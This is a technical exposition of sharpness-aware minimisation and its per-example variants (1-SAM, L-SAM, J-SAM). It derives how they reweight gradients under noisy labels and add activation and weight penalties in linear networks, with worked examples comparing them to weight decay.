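When some training labels are wrong, test accuracy peaks partway through training, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can raise that peak even in a one-layer model. Because the Jacobian of a one-layer model is fixed, the shrinkage terms of the two-layer result cannot appear, so any benefit must come through the logit scale.

### The objective and the update

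SAM dates from 2020. It replaces the loss at the current weights with the worst loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + δ) over all δ with ||δ|| ≤ ρ.

Sharpness-aware minimisation seeks flat minima, where the loss changes little when the weights move, because they often go with better performance on new data. For a single weight θ with loss ½aθ², the highest loss within a distance ρ of the minimum is ½aρ². This is ten times as large for a = 10 as for a = 1, although the loss at the minimum is zero in both cases.

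Finding the worst δ exactly is expensive, so SAM uses the first-order approximation L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + δ·∇L(θ). The right-hand side is largest when δ points along the gradient and has the full length ρ:

δ = ρ ∇L(θ)/||∇L(θ)||.

Each update then takes two steps. The first computes the gradient at θ to get δ. The second computes the gradient at θ + δ and applies it to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + δ).

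The second step treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on θ. An update costs two gradient computations instead of one.

### One perturbation per example or one for all

In batch SAM, L is the average loss over a batch, and all examples in the batch share the same δ. In 1-SAM, each example i has its own perturbation, δ_i = ρ∇ℓ_i/||∇ℓ_i||, and the update averages the gradients ∇ℓ_i(θ + δ_i). Batch SAM therefore minimises the average loss under a single worst-case perturbation, whereas 1-SAM minimises the average of each example's worst-case loss. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) points out that the usual theoretical justification for SAM concerns a single perturbation for the whole training set, while the practical gains come from perturbing small groups of examples.

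Baek and colleagues split 1-SAM further, using the two factors of each example's gradient. Write f(x; θ) for the output at weights θ. The directions in which the three methods move the weights for one example are

1-SAM: t σ(−t f(x; θ + δ)) ∇f(x; θ + δ)

L-SAM: t σ(−t f(x; θ + δ)) ∇f(x; θ)

J-SAM: t σ(−t f(x; θ)) ∇f(x; θ + δ).

L-SAM applies the perturbation only to the logit scale, and J-SAM applies it only to the Jacobian.

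### A constant shift in the margin

Because the Jacobian of the one-layer model f(x) = β·x is always x, L-SAM is identical to 1-SAM, and J-SAM is identical to SGD.

The loss gradient on one example is −t s x, with length s||x||. Dividing by the length cancels s, which leaves

δ = −ρ t x/||x||.

Every example gets a perturbation of full length ρ, however well the model already fits it. The output changes from β·x to β·x − ρt||x||, so 1-SAM moves β in the direction

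t σ(−t β·x + ρ||x||) x.

The margin of an example is m = t β·x, which is positive when the model's prediction matches the label. The only change 1-SAM makes is to subtract ρ||x|| from the margin before computing the logit scale.

Since ρ||x|| does not depend on β, this direction is also the negative gradient of log(1 + exp(−m + ρ||x||)). Andriushchenko and Flammarion give the same expression for the worst loss within distance ρ, so the first-order approximation is exact here. 1-SAM in a one-layer model is therefore gradient descent on this shifted loss.

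They also use the formula to question the flatness explanation. The increase from the ordinary loss to the worst nearby loss depends on β only through the training margins. Two coefficient vectors with the same training outputs are equally sharp by this measure, so it cannot predict which will do better on new data.

### Low-loss examples gain most

The shift increases every example's gradient, but by different factors. Write C = ρ||x||. Since σ(−m) = 1/(1 + eᵐ), the factor is

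F(m) = σ(−m + C)/σ(−m) = (1 + eᵐ)/(1 + e^(m−C)).

Baek and colleagues' lemma states that F increases with m whenever C > 0. To prove it, differentiate the quotient. The numerator of the derivative is

eᵐ(1 + e^(m−C)) − (1 + eᵐ)e^(m−C) = eᵐ(1 − e^(−C)),

which is positive, and the denominator is a square. So among inputs of equal length, those with a larger margin, and hence a lower loss, gain by a larger factor. F rises from 1 for badly misfitted examples towards e^C for very well-fitted ones.

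With C = 1, the values are as follows.

| Margin m | Logit scale, SGD | Logit scale, 1-SAM | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 1.86 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 1.46 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 1.03 |

1-SAM cuts the twentyfold gap between the gradients at margins −3 and 3 to a factor of about 8.

The condition on length matters because a longer input has a larger C. But F(m) is always below 1 + eᵐ, so an example with margin −3 gains less than 5%, however long its input is.

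### Why this helps with wrong labels

The reweighting helps even without information about which labels are wrong, because a model usually fits the correctly labelled examples first. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved this for a linear classifier in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. Their data form two Gaussian clusters centred at v and −v, with a random fraction of the labels replaced by coin flips. The number of dimensions is slightly below the number of examples, and both grow large.

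At the start, all examples have similar logit scales, so the gradient points roughly along the average of the labelled inputs. This average is close to the direction of v because most labels are correct. As the model learns that direction, the logit scales of the correctly labelled examples shrink and those of the mislabelled ones grow. The mislabelled examples then dominate the gradient, which turns towards directions perpendicular to v. In high dimensions, there are enough of these directions for the classifier to eventually memorise every wrong label.

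In a simplified example, 60 examples are correctly labelled, 40 are mislabelled, and the model favours the true class by the same amount a on all of them. The correct labels then have margin a and the wrong ones −a. Under SGD, every logit scale is ½ at a = 0, so the correct examples outweigh the mislabelled ones by 30 to 20. The two groups contribute equally when 60σ(−a) = 40σ(a), which happens at a = log 1.5, or about 0.41. Under 1-SAM with ρ||x|| = 1, this balance point moves to about 0.73. The correct examples therefore determine the shared direction for longer, and the model learns more of it before the mislabelled examples dominate.

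Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024) stress in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* that 1-SAM also increases the gradients of mislabelled examples. The benefit therefore depends on the gradients of correctly labelled examples increasing more. It also depends on low loss being a good sign of a correct label. If an example is correctly labelled but unusual, and the model still gets it wrong, its gradient increases as little as a mislabelled example's.

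### The toy Gaussian experiment

Baek and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions. Each example has a true class y of +1 or −1. The first input coordinate is 2y and carries all the signal. The other 999 coordinates are Gaussian noise with variance 1/999 each, so the noise vector has length about 1. There are 500 training examples, 40% of them with flipped labels, and 1,000 test examples with correct labels. They compared full-batch gradient descent with 1-SAM at values of ρ from 0 to 0.18, with a step size of 0.01 and no weight decay.

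The best test accuracy during training rose steadily with ρ. In every run, the ratio of the average gradient length on correctly labelled examples to that on mislabelled ones fell during training, but it fell more slowly when ρ was larger. The lemma predicts this pattern. In these settings the inputs have length about 2.2, so ρ||x|| is at most 0.4 and no gradient grows by more than about 50%.

Baek and colleagues found that larger step sizes improved the best accuracy only slightly, for both gradient descent and 1-SAM. They tested this because 1-SAM lengthens every gradient, which could have explained its gain.

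Baek and colleagues also showed that as ρ becomes very large, every logit scale approaches 1, so examples of equal length count equally throughout training and each update is the average of t_i x_i. In the toy data, the first coordinate of that average is about (0.6 − 0.4) × 2 = 0.4, and the noise averages out as the number of examples grows, so the direction approaches that of the best possible classifier. Ridge regression with a very strong penalty also ends up pointing along the average of t_i x_i. Baek and colleagues take this shared limit as a reason to think that SAM and weight decay have similar effects, but it doesn't establish that the two behave alike at ordinary strengths.

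Gradient descent from β = 0 also takes its first step in this direction, because all logit scales start at ½. A large ρ keeps the updates in that direction for the rest of training. This matters most when the starting weights are random, as in the main experiment, because it then takes many steps for the learned changes to outweigh them.

Baek and colleagues report similar curves when training starts from β = 0, which is hard to reconcile with the settings they list. The noise part of the average has length only about 0.045, so the first step alone should classify practically every test example correctly at any ρ, leaving no room for improvement. Either the noise was larger than stated or the curves were less similar than reported. This uncertainty affects the size of the gain in this experiment but not the lemma.

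### Why batch SAM does not help

In the same experiment, batch SAM with one perturbation for all 500 examples gave almost no improvement at ordinary values of ρ. Its perturbation reduces the margin of example i by

(ρ/||∇L||) · (1/n) Σ_j s_j t_i t_j x_i·x_j

instead of the constant ρ||x_i||. The contribution of example i itself is proportional to s_i, so it is largest for the examples with the highest loss. The signal coordinate works the other way early in training. While the correct examples dominate, it reduces the margins of correct examples and increases those of wrong ones, but this effect disappears as the two sides come into balance. Baek and colleagues accordingly found some benefit only in the first few steps, and only with an enormous ρ, such as 100,000. One reason for the difference in scale is that a single vector of length ρ has to serve every example. Once noise dominates the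 gradient, each example's own part of the shift is roughly ρ/√500, or ρ/22.

Batch SAM with a large ρ reached a flatter point than the other methods, measured by the trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix, but had lower test accuracy. For the logistic loss, this trace is the average of s(1 − s)||x||², which falls as the model becomes more confident in the training labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

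Batch SAM can still help in one-layer regression, by a different mechanism. Behdin and Mazumder (2023), in *On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, analysed least squares with random noise in the numerical targets. They left out the normalisation, so the perturbation is ρ times the gradient. Along a principal direction in which the inputs have average squared size γ, each step of gradient descent leaves a fraction 1 − ηγ of the remaining distance to the least-squares value. Batch SAM leaves

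1 − ηγ − ηργ².

If ηγ = 0.1 and ργ = 0.5, gradient descent has covered 65% of the distance after ten steps and batch SAM 80%. The extra speed is greatest in directions where the inputs vary most, but it applies equally to the signal and the noise in the targets. At every step, batch SAM therefore has less error from unlearned signal than gradient descent, and more from fitted noise. Behdin and Mazumder prove that its total error is lower if the noise is modest and training stops early enough. Unlike 1-SAM, batch SAM does not favour examples that the model already fits.

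### The same limit by a different path

If some linear classifier fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones, SAM eventually loses its advantage. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied SAM flow, the continuous-time version of SAM, in a one-layer model with the logistic loss. They proved that for almost every separable dataset, any ρ and any starting weights, the direction of β converges to the max-margin direction, as it does under gradient descent. The result also holds for a variant that moves every weight by ρ in the direction of its gradient's sign.

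The proof relies on the perturbation having bounded length. The perturbation can change any training margin by at most ρ times the length of the longest input, so late in training it multiplies each example's gradient by a bounded factor. This factor is too small to offset the exponential decay that makes the support vectors dominate the gradient. Moon and colleagues write β as β̂ log τ plus a remainder, as Soudry and colleagues did for gradient descent, and show that the remainder grows no faster than √(log τ).

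The theorem's flow uses the same perturbation for all examples, so the theorem covers batch SAM. For 1-SAM, the shifted loss leads to the same conclusion. Once an example is well fitted, log(1 + exp(−m + C)) is close to e^C e^(−m), which is the usual exponential loss multiplied by a constant. Such constant factors change the remainder but not the leading term.

The earlier example with inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1, shows the effect. Under the exponential approximation, 1-SAM gives

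β₁ = ½ log(1 + 4e^(2ρ)τ) and β₂ = log(1 + e^ρ τ).

The ratio β₂/β₁ approaches 2 for every ρ. At τ = 1,000, it is 1.67 for gradient descent and 1.54 for 1-SAM with ρ = 1. At τ = 1,000,000, it is 1.82 and 1.72, respectively. In this example, 1-SAM turns more slowly towards the max-margin direction because it gives extra weight to the longer input.

Baek and colleagues' toy data have twice as many dimensions as training examples, so a linear classifier can fit all the flipped labels. Gradient descent, batch SAM and 1-SAM all eventually converge to the same direction, which fits these labels. The accuracy reached before then is higher with 1-SAM, so a practitioner has to stop training early to benefit.

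The theorem does not apply when no linear classifier fits all the labels. The logistic loss then has a finite minimum, and the shifted loss generally has a different one. For example, if the 60 correct and 40 mislabelled examples above all share an input direction, gradient descent converges to a = 0.41 and 1-SAM to 0.73. Baek and colleagues found higher peak accuracy with 1-SAM when they had more training examples than dimensions, so its advantage does not require a model large enough to memorise the wrong labels.

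## The derivation: penalties on hidden activations and last-layer weights

In a one-layer model, J-SAM is identical to SGD because the Jacobian doesn't depend on the weights. Adding a second layer makes the Jacobian depend on the weights, so the two methods differ. In Proposition 4.1, Baek and colleagues show that for binary classification in a two-layer linear network, J-SAM approximately reduces to SGD with L2 penalties on the hidden activations and the last-layer weights.

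### The update, line by line

Take one example with input x and label t. Its loss gradient has the blocks −t s v xᵀ for W and −t s z for v, and its length is sJ. Scaling it to length ρ cancels s and leaves the perturbations

−ρ t v xᵀ/J for W, and −ρ t z/J for v.

At the perturbed weights, the last layer is v − ρ t z/J, and the hidden activation is

(W − ρ t v xᵀ/J)x = z − (ρ t ||x||²/J) v.

J-SAM keeps the factor t s from the original weights and takes the Jacobian from the perturbed ones. The Jacobian block for W is the last layer times xᵀ, so J-SAM moves W in the direction

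t s (v − ρ t z/J) xᵀ = t s v xᵀ − (ρ s/J) z xᵀ,

where the last step uses t² = 1. The block for v is the hidden activation, so J-SAM moves v in the direction

t s (z − ρ t ||x||² v/J) = t s z − (ρ s ||x||²/J) v.

The terms t s v xᵀ and t s z make up the SGD step. The other two terms are scaled gradients of squared-norm penalties. The gradient of ½||z||² = ½||Wx||² with respect to W is z xᵀ, and the gradient of ½||v||² with respect to v is v. J-SAM therefore takes the SGD step and also descends ½||z||² with strength ρs/J and ½||v||² with strength ρs||x||²/J. The label affects these extra terms only through s, so they shrink z and v whatever the class.

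Perturbing v changes the Jacobian block for W, which produces the penalty on z, and perturbing W changes the block for v, which produces the penalty on v. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) considers a variant that perturbs only the last layer, which it calls LSAM (not the L-SAM discussed here). By direct calculation, the Jacobian part of that variant adds −ρs∇||z|| to the update for W and leaves the update for v unchanged, so the penalty on the last-layer weights disappears.

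### The two penalties are one gradient

Baek and colleagues' proof ends with the two updates. A further direct calculation combines them. Differentiating J = sqrt(||z||² + ||x||² ||v||²) gives

∇_W J = z xᵀ/J and ∇_v J = ||x||² v/J.

These are the two shrinkage terms without the factor −ρs. The whole J-SAM direction is therefore

t s ∇f − ρ s ∇J.

J-SAM follows the SGD direction while also reducing the Jacobian norm. Squaring and adding the entries of ∇J shows that its length is always ||x||, whatever the weights. The extra term then has length ρs||x||, compared with sJ for the SGD term, so their ratio is

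ρ||x||/J.

This ratio is the same for well-fitted and badly fitted examples with the same J. Since J is at least ||x|| ||v||, the ratio is at most ρ/||v||. With ρ = 0.01, the value that Baek and colleagues used in their image experiments, and a last layer of length 1, the extra term would be at most 1% as long as the SGD term. The extra term therefore has little effect in a single step, but its effect can accumulate because the SGD terms of different examples often cancel, while the shrinkage terms for v all point along −v.

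The formula is exact for every ρ because f is bilinear: it is linear in W when v is fixed, and linear in v when W is fixed. Its gradient is then a linear function of all the weights, so a first-order expansion of the gradient has no remainder. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. The perturbation is δ = −ρ t ∇f/J, so

∇f(θ + δ) = ∇f + Hδ = ∇f − (ρ t/J) H∇f.

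H∇f is the gradient of ½||∇f||² = ½J², so it equals J∇J. Multiplying by t s gives the formula above. The same steps hold in any smooth network with one output, up to an error of order ρ², so J-SAM also adds −ρs∇J there to first order. In the two-layer linear network, the formula is exact and J is simple enough to read as penalties on z and v.

### What "approximately" covers

The word "approximately" in the proposition refers to the difference between these updates and gradient descent with ordinary L2 penalties, since the algebra is exact.

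Unlike an ordinary penalty's fixed strength, the strength here depends on s, which falls towards zero as the model fits the example, and on J, which changes with the weights. A misfitted example therefore shrinks the weights much more than a well-fitted one with the same input. Dividing by J also changes how the shrinkage scales with the weights. Doubling all the weights doubles the gradient of ½||z||² + ½||x||²||v||² with respect to each layer, but also doubles J, so ∇J keeps the same length. Baek and colleagues accordingly describe the regularisation as closer to the norm than to the squared norm.

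A more serious difference is that s∇J is in general not the gradient of any fixed function. As noted earlier, it could be one only if s depended on the weights through J alone, but s depends on them through f, which can vary separately from J as long as J² is at least 2||x|| |f|. For example, when ||x|| = 1 and t = +1, the weights can follow a closed path with four steps. J rises from 3 to 4 while f = 0 and s = 0.5, f rises to 2 while J stays fixed, J falls back to 3 while s = 0.12, and f returns to 0 while J stays fixed. A fixed penalty would end at its starting value, so if s∇J were its gradient, the contributions of s∇J along the path would add up to zero. They add up to 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38.

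With a single training example, the problem is only one of speed. By direct calculation, J-SAM moves the weights in the direction

s ∇(m − ρJ),

where m = t f is the margin. The factor s is positive and affects how fast the weights move but not where they go. In continuous time the path is therefore that of gradient ascent on a fixed function, the margin minus ρ times the Jacobian norm. Moon and colleagues use the same device for diagonal networks, dividing out the slope of the loss to study the path of SAM on one example. The 1-SAM direction is also a positive multiple of ∇(m − ρJ), so on one example 1-SAM and J-SAM follow the same path at different speeds. L-SAM likewise follows the path of SGD.

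This no longer works with several examples, because each has its own s and the relative sizes change during training. The shrinkage does keep a simple form, though. Let P be the average of (s_i/J_i) x_i x_iᵀ over the batch. The J-SAM step is then the SGD step plus

−ρ W P for W, and −ρ tr(P) v for v,

where tr(P), the trace, is the sum of P's diagonal entries. The last layer shrinks by the same proportion in every direction. The first layer shrinks only in how it responds to the training inputs, and most strongly along long inputs that the model misfits.

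These terms also break the conservation law of gradient flow. In continuous time, J-SAM changes ||W||² − ||v||² at the rate

−2ρ × average of (s_i/J_i)(||z_i||² − ||x_i||² ||v||²).

Take x = (1, 0) as the only training input. Network A from the first section has ||z||² = 1 and ||v||² = 25, so its imbalance of −23 rises. Network B has ||z||² = 9 and ||v||² = 1, so its imbalance of +24 falls. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (Li, Zhang and He, 2024) analyses SAM on the product of two vectors, which is this network with one input of length 1. It proves that SAM makes the lengths of the two vectors more equal, at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. Noisier data keep the slope larger, so the balancing is faster. The factor s has the same role here.

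### A worked example

Let x = (1, 0), z = (1, 2), v = (2, 0) and ρ = 0.3. Then f = 2, J = √(5 + 4) = 3 and ρ/J = 0.1. Since the second entry of x is zero, the example affects only the first column of W, which equals z.

With t = +1, the perturbation changes the last-layer weights to (1.9, −0.2) and the hidden activation to (0.8, 2). The output falls from 2 to 1.12, and the logit scale rises from 0.119 to 0.246. With t = −1, the perturbation has the opposite sign and changes the last-layer weights to (2.1, 0.2) and the hidden activation to (1.2, 2). The output rises from 2 to 2.92, and the logit scale rises from 0.881 to 0.949.

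The table gives the resulting directions. A step of size η is η times the direction shown. The last column gives the rate at which each direction changes f.

| Label | Method | First column of W | v | Rate of change of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | SGD | (0.238, 0) | (0.119, 0.238) | 1.07 |
| +1 | J-SAM | (0.226, −0.024) | (0.095, 0.238) | 1.03 |
| +1 | L-SAM | (0.492, 0) | (0.246, 0.492) | 2.21 |
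| −1 | SGD | (−1.762, 0) | (−0.881, −1.762) | −7.93 |
| −1 | J-SAM | (−1.850, −0.176) | (−1.057, −1.762) | −8.28 |
| −1 | L-SAM | (−1.898, 0) | (−0.949, −1.898) | −8.54 |

The J-SAM rows differ from the SGD rows by the two shrinkage terms, −0.1s(1, 2) in the column for W and −0.1s(2, 0) in the column for v. For each label, the combined difference is 10% as long as the SGD step. J-SAM also changes the direction of the step. The second entry in the column for W is zero under SGD, but J-SAM reduces the second entry of z even though that entry currently contributes nothing to the output. L-SAM keeps the direction of the SGD step and only lengthens it, by a factor of 2.06 for the label +1 and 1.08 for the label −1.

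### The shrinkage can push towards a wrong label

Suppose this example's true class is +1, so the rows with t = −1 describe a labelling error the model has not yet fitted. SGD lowers f at a rate of 7.93, and J-SAM lowers it slightly faster.

The reason is that shrinkage always moves the output towards zero. By direct calculation, the shrinkage terms change f at the rate

−2ρ s ||x||² f/J.

Both z and v shrink by the same proportion, which accounts for the 2. If the label is correct and f has the right sign, the shrinkage works against the SGD term. If the label is wrong but f still has the sign of the true class, both lower the model's confidence in the true class. Adding the SGD term gives the full effect of J-SAM on the example's own output:

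t s J² (1 − 2ρ||x||² m/J³).

The bracket is below 1 for an example the model fits and above 1 for one it misfits. In the worked example, it is 0.956 for t = +1 and 1.044 for t = −1. Under SGD, the mislabelled version changes f 7.4 times as fast as the correctly labelled one. J-SAM raises this ratio to 8.1, while L-SAM lowers it to 3.9.

The same thing happens in the earlier case, where 60 correct and 40 wrong labels share an input direction. Under SGD, the pulls from the correct and wrong labels balance when the model favours the true class by 0.41. Under J-SAM with ρ = 0.1 and ||x|| = J = 1, they balance at about 0.29, so the wrong labels start to dominate the shared direction sooner. In the one-layer model, 1-SAM instead raised the balance point.

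Proposition 4.1 therefore doesn't by itself explain robustness to wrong labels. Yet Baek and colleagues found that J-SAM retains almost all of 1-SAM's benefit in networks with more than one layer, so another mechanism must be at work. They suggest that it operates through the size of the outputs over the course of training. If no output exceeds C in absolute value, every logit scale lies between σ(−C) and σ(C), and the largest is at most

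σ(C)/σ(−C) = e^C

times the smallest. For C = 3 this is about 20, and for C = 1 it is about 2.7. Smaller outputs keep the loss of correctly labelled examples from vanishing and limit the loss of mislabelled ones, so the correct majority keeps more of its influence on the gradient.

Baek and colleagues call this implicit up-weighting and present it as a hypothesis. The effect could outweigh the small immediate push towards wrong labels because shrinking v lowers the outputs on all examples, and this carries over to later steps. Rescaling a classifier's outputs leaves its predictions unchanged, so to improve predictions, the smaller outputs must also change which features the network goes on to learn.

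### The gradient-norm penalty has two opposing parts

1-SAM perturbs the logit scale as well as the Jacobian. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, use the fact that, to first order in ρ, a SAM step on one example is a gradient step on the loss plus ρ||∇ℓ||. In their two-layer ReLU network, this also produces a term that reduces activations. In the linear network with the logistic loss, the penalty is

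ρ||∇ℓ|| = ρ s J.

By the product rule, descending it adds two terms to the SGD direction:

−ρ s ∇J, from the Jacobian, and −ρ J ∇s = ρ s(1 − s) J t ∇f, from the logit scale.

The Jacobian term is the extra term in J-SAM. The logit term points in the same direction as the SGD step and lengthens it by a factor of 1 + ρ(1 − s)J. L-SAM does the same to first order.

The penalty is correct to first order in ρ even though SAM treats its perturbation as constant, which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) describes as a stop-gradient approximation. In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) write out the term that SAM drops. This term contains a projection that removes everything parallel to the original gradient, so direct calculation shows that it vanishes to first order in ρ.

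Dauphin and colleagues also divide the second-derivative matrix of the loss into two parts. One, the Gauss–Newton part, treats the model's output as linear in its weights. The other, which they call the nonlinear modelling error, contains the second derivatives of the model itself. For the logistic loss the split is

∇²ℓ = s(1 − s) ∇f ∇fᵀ − t s H.

The Gauss–Newton part gives the logit term, and the part with H gives the Jacobian term. Dauphin and colleagues note that many analyses drop the part with H because it vanishes when the model fits the data exactly. For a two-layer linear network, dropping it would remove both shrinkage terms and leave only a longer SGD step.

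The two terms pull in opposite directions on a correctly classified example. Their inner product is

−2ρ² s²(1 − s) ||x||² m,

which is negative whenever the prediction matches the label in the training data. For such an example, the logit term lowers s by raising the margin, while the Jacobian term lowers J by shrinking the weights, which reduces the margin. When the prediction and the label disagree, both terms move the output towards the label. The cosine of the angle between them is −2||x||m/J², or −0.44 for t = +1 in the worked example and +0.44 for t = −1.

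The two terms oppose each other, but the logit term is (1 − s)J²/||x|| times as long as the Jacobian term. In the worked example this ratio is 7.9 for t = +1 and 1.1 for t = −1, so on the well-fitted example 1-SAM mostly accelerates the fit. A smaller J would give the shrinkage more relative weight.

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) derive the same split for general networks in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*. They measured the overlap between the two terms in transformers trained on images and on text, and found it negative through most of training. This agrees with the formula for correctly classified examples. However, the formula is exact only for linear networks, and their measurements concern the gradient of the average loss. They also proposed Functional-SAM, a general version of J-SAM.

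With the squared loss, the residual is r = f(x) − y and the penalty is ρ|r|J, with |r| replacing s in the shrinkage term. The parts oppose each other when the output has the same sign as the target but is too small in magnitude, because fitting the example then requires an output larger in magnitude.

Instead of stopping at first order in ρ, one can calculate the perturbed margin exactly. In the two-layer linear network it is

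m(1 + ρ²||x||²/J²) − ρJ.

If we ignore the correction with ρ², 1-SAM is gradient descent on

log(1 + exp(−m + ρJ)).

In a one-layer model, J = ||x||, and the loss becomes the shifted loss from the previous section. Both models therefore subtract ρ times the Jacobian norm from the margin, but only the two-layer network can reduce the amount subtracted.

The omitted correction is small, changing the margin by at most ρ²||x||/2. In the worked example with t = +1, it changes the logit scale from 0.250 to 0.246. The first-order penalty is less accurate on the same example, where it predicts that the logit scale grows by a factor of 1.79 and the actual factor is 2.06. So although J-SAM alone doesn't descend a fixed objective, the full 1-SAM update comes close to doing so.

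### One perturbation for the whole batch

Baek and colleagues analyse batch SAM only for the one-layer model, but the two-layer case follows by direct calculation. Let q be the average of t_i s_i x_i over the batch. The average loss has the gradient −v qᵀ with respect to W and −Wq with respect to v, as though the batch consisted of a single example whose input was q. Its length is

G = sqrt(||Wq||² + ||q||² ||v||²).

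If the shared perturbation affects only the Jacobians, the update is the SGD step plus

−(ρ/G) (Wq) qᵀ for W, and −(ρ||q||²/G) v for v.

These are the earlier shrinkage terms, except that q replaces x and includes the logit scales. With one example, q = t s x and G = sJ, and the formulas agree with Proposition 4.1.

Batch SAM applies each label's sign before averaging, so examples can cancel in q. In 1-SAM, each example shrinks the weights in proportion to s_i, whatever its label. In the earlier case of 60 correct and 40 wrong labels, the two groups have logit scales of 0.4 and 0.6 at SGD's balance point, so they cancel exactly, and both q and the batch gradient are zero. Batch SAM's shrinkage disappears as q approaches zero. The logit scales still average 0.48, so 1-SAM continues to shrink the weights at close to its initial strength.

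Cancellation can occur even when every label is correct. If 128 inputs of length 1 are perpendicular to one another and have the same logit scale s, then q has length s/√128, about an eleventh of s. The shrinkage term of batch SAM therefore has length ρ||q||, compared with ρs for each example's term in 1-SAM. By the triangle inequality, ρ||q|| cannot exceed the average length of the separate terms.

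Li and colleagues prove a related result for a version of SAM that perturbs each of several subsets of a batch separately. How fast it balances their two vectors depends on the average absolute slope of the loss across the subsets, which is always at least the absolute value of the average slope. Slopes of opposite sign cancel less within smaller subsets. Both calculations give a reason why separate perturbations regularise more strongly, but neither shows that the stronger regularisation improves test accuracy.

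### Several classes and a third layer

The proposition covers binary classification. With K classes, the last layer becomes a matrix V with one row per class, and a vector g replaces t s. It is the difference between the correct one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and the model's predicted probabilities. Let N be the length of the example's full gradient. By direct calculation, J-SAM then adds

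−(ρ||g||²/N) z xᵀ to the direction for W, and −(ρ||x||²/N) g gᵀV to the direction for V.

The penalty on z keeps its form, but the penalty on the last layer now shrinks V only along the example's error g. If the model puts much of its probability for a cat image on dog and almost none on classes other than cat and dog, the penalty mainly shrinks the difference between the cat and dog rows, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty would shrink all the rows.

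A third layer changes J itself. Let f(x) = v·(W₂W₁x), with hidden activations z₁ = W₁x and z₂ = W₂z₁. The Jacobian blocks for v, W₂ and W₁ are z₂, v z₁ᵀ and (W₂ᵀv)xᵀ, so

J² = ||z₂||² + ||v||² ||z₁||² + ||x||² ||W₂ᵀv||².

The activations of both hidden layers now appear in J. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* describes the squared gradient norm of a multi-layer linear network similarly, as a weighted sum of the squared activations at each layer. The weights in this sum depend on the layers above. In the two-layer network, the penalty on v depends only on its length, but here J also contains ||W₂ᵀv||, the length of the vector that turns the first hidden activation into the output. Reducing J therefore shrinks the product of the upper layers as well as v itself, and W₂ receives two different shrinkage terms:

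−(ρs/J) z₂z₁ᵀ and −(ρs||x||²/J) v(W₂ᵀv)ᵀ.

The formula −ρs∇J is also no longer exact, because f is now a product of three layers and its gradient is quadratic in the weights. Perturbing W₂ and v together adds a term to the direction for W₁:

(ρ² s m/J²) z₁xᵀ.

For a correctly classified example, m is positive, so this term enlarges z₁ and partly offsets the shrinkage. Suppose each layer is a single weight equal to 1, with x = 1, t = +1 and ρ = 0.3. Then J = √3, and the perturbation lowers each weight to 0.827. Each Jacobian entry falls from 1 to 0.684, while the first-order formula gives 0.654. Baek and colleagues likewise note that in deeper networks the exact J-SAM update is more complicated than SGD with penalties on weights and activations.

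## What the two penalties select, compared with weight decay

J-SAM's two extra terms both reduce the Jacobian norm J. To see which solutions they favour, we can replace their varying coefficients with a fixed one and treat the average of J² over the training data as an explicit penalty. If each example's factor s/J is held at its current value, J-SAM's extra terms are a gradient step on a weighted average of J², so the explicit penalty differs only in how it weights the examples.

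### A small Jacobian norm limits the output

For one example, f = v·z, so |f| is at most ||v|| ||z||. Also, (||z|| − ||x|| ||v||)² is never negative, which rearranges to ||z||² + ||x||² ||v||² ≥ 2||x|| ||v|| ||z||. Together these give

J² ≥ 2||x|| |f|.

The absolute value of the output is therefore at most J²/(2||x||). Equality requires z to be parallel to v with ||z|| = ||x|| ||v||, which is equivalent to zzᵀ = ||x||² vvᵀ. Networks A and B both output 3 on x = (1, 0), so J² must be at least 6 in each, and it is 26 in A and 10 in B.

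### The smallest penalty over a dataset

Let S be the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the training inputs. Its trace, tr(S), is the average squared input length. Let f_rms be the root-mean-square training output, which equals sqrt(βᵀSβ). By direct calculation,

mean of J² = ||W S^{1/2}||² + tr(S) ||v||²

≥ 2 sqrt(tr(S)) ||W S^{1/2}|| ||v||

≥ 2 sqrt(tr(S)) ||S^{1/2} Wᵀv||

= 2 sqrt(tr(S)) f_rms.

The first inequality follows from the same argument as for one example. The second holds because multiplying a vector by a matrix increases its length by at most a factor of the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The last line uses Wᵀv = β.

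Both inequalities can be equalities at once. Equality in the second requires every column of W S^{1/2} to be a multiple of v. If the inputs span the whole space, then W = vβᵀ/||v||², so every row of W is parallel to β. Equality in the first then fixes the size of the last layer at ||v||² = f_rms/sqrt(tr(S)). If the inputs span only part of the space, the condition on W applies only on that part.

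Weight decay penalises ||W||² + ||v||² instead. The same two steps give

||W||² + ||v||² ≥ 2||W|| ||v|| ≥ 2||β||,

with equality for the balanced network, where every row of W is again parallel to β but ||v||² = ||β||. With several outputs, the minimum is twice the nuclear norm of the coefficient matrix, a known identity that Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, use throughout.

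The table compares four networks with β = (3, 4) on the training inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1).

| Network | Squared length of W | Squared length of v | Sum | Mean of J² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 25 | 27 | 65 |
| B | 25 | 1 | 26 | 28.5 |
| Smallest sum (weight decay) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17.7 |
| Smallest mean of J² | 7.75 | 3.22 | 10.97 | 16.1 |

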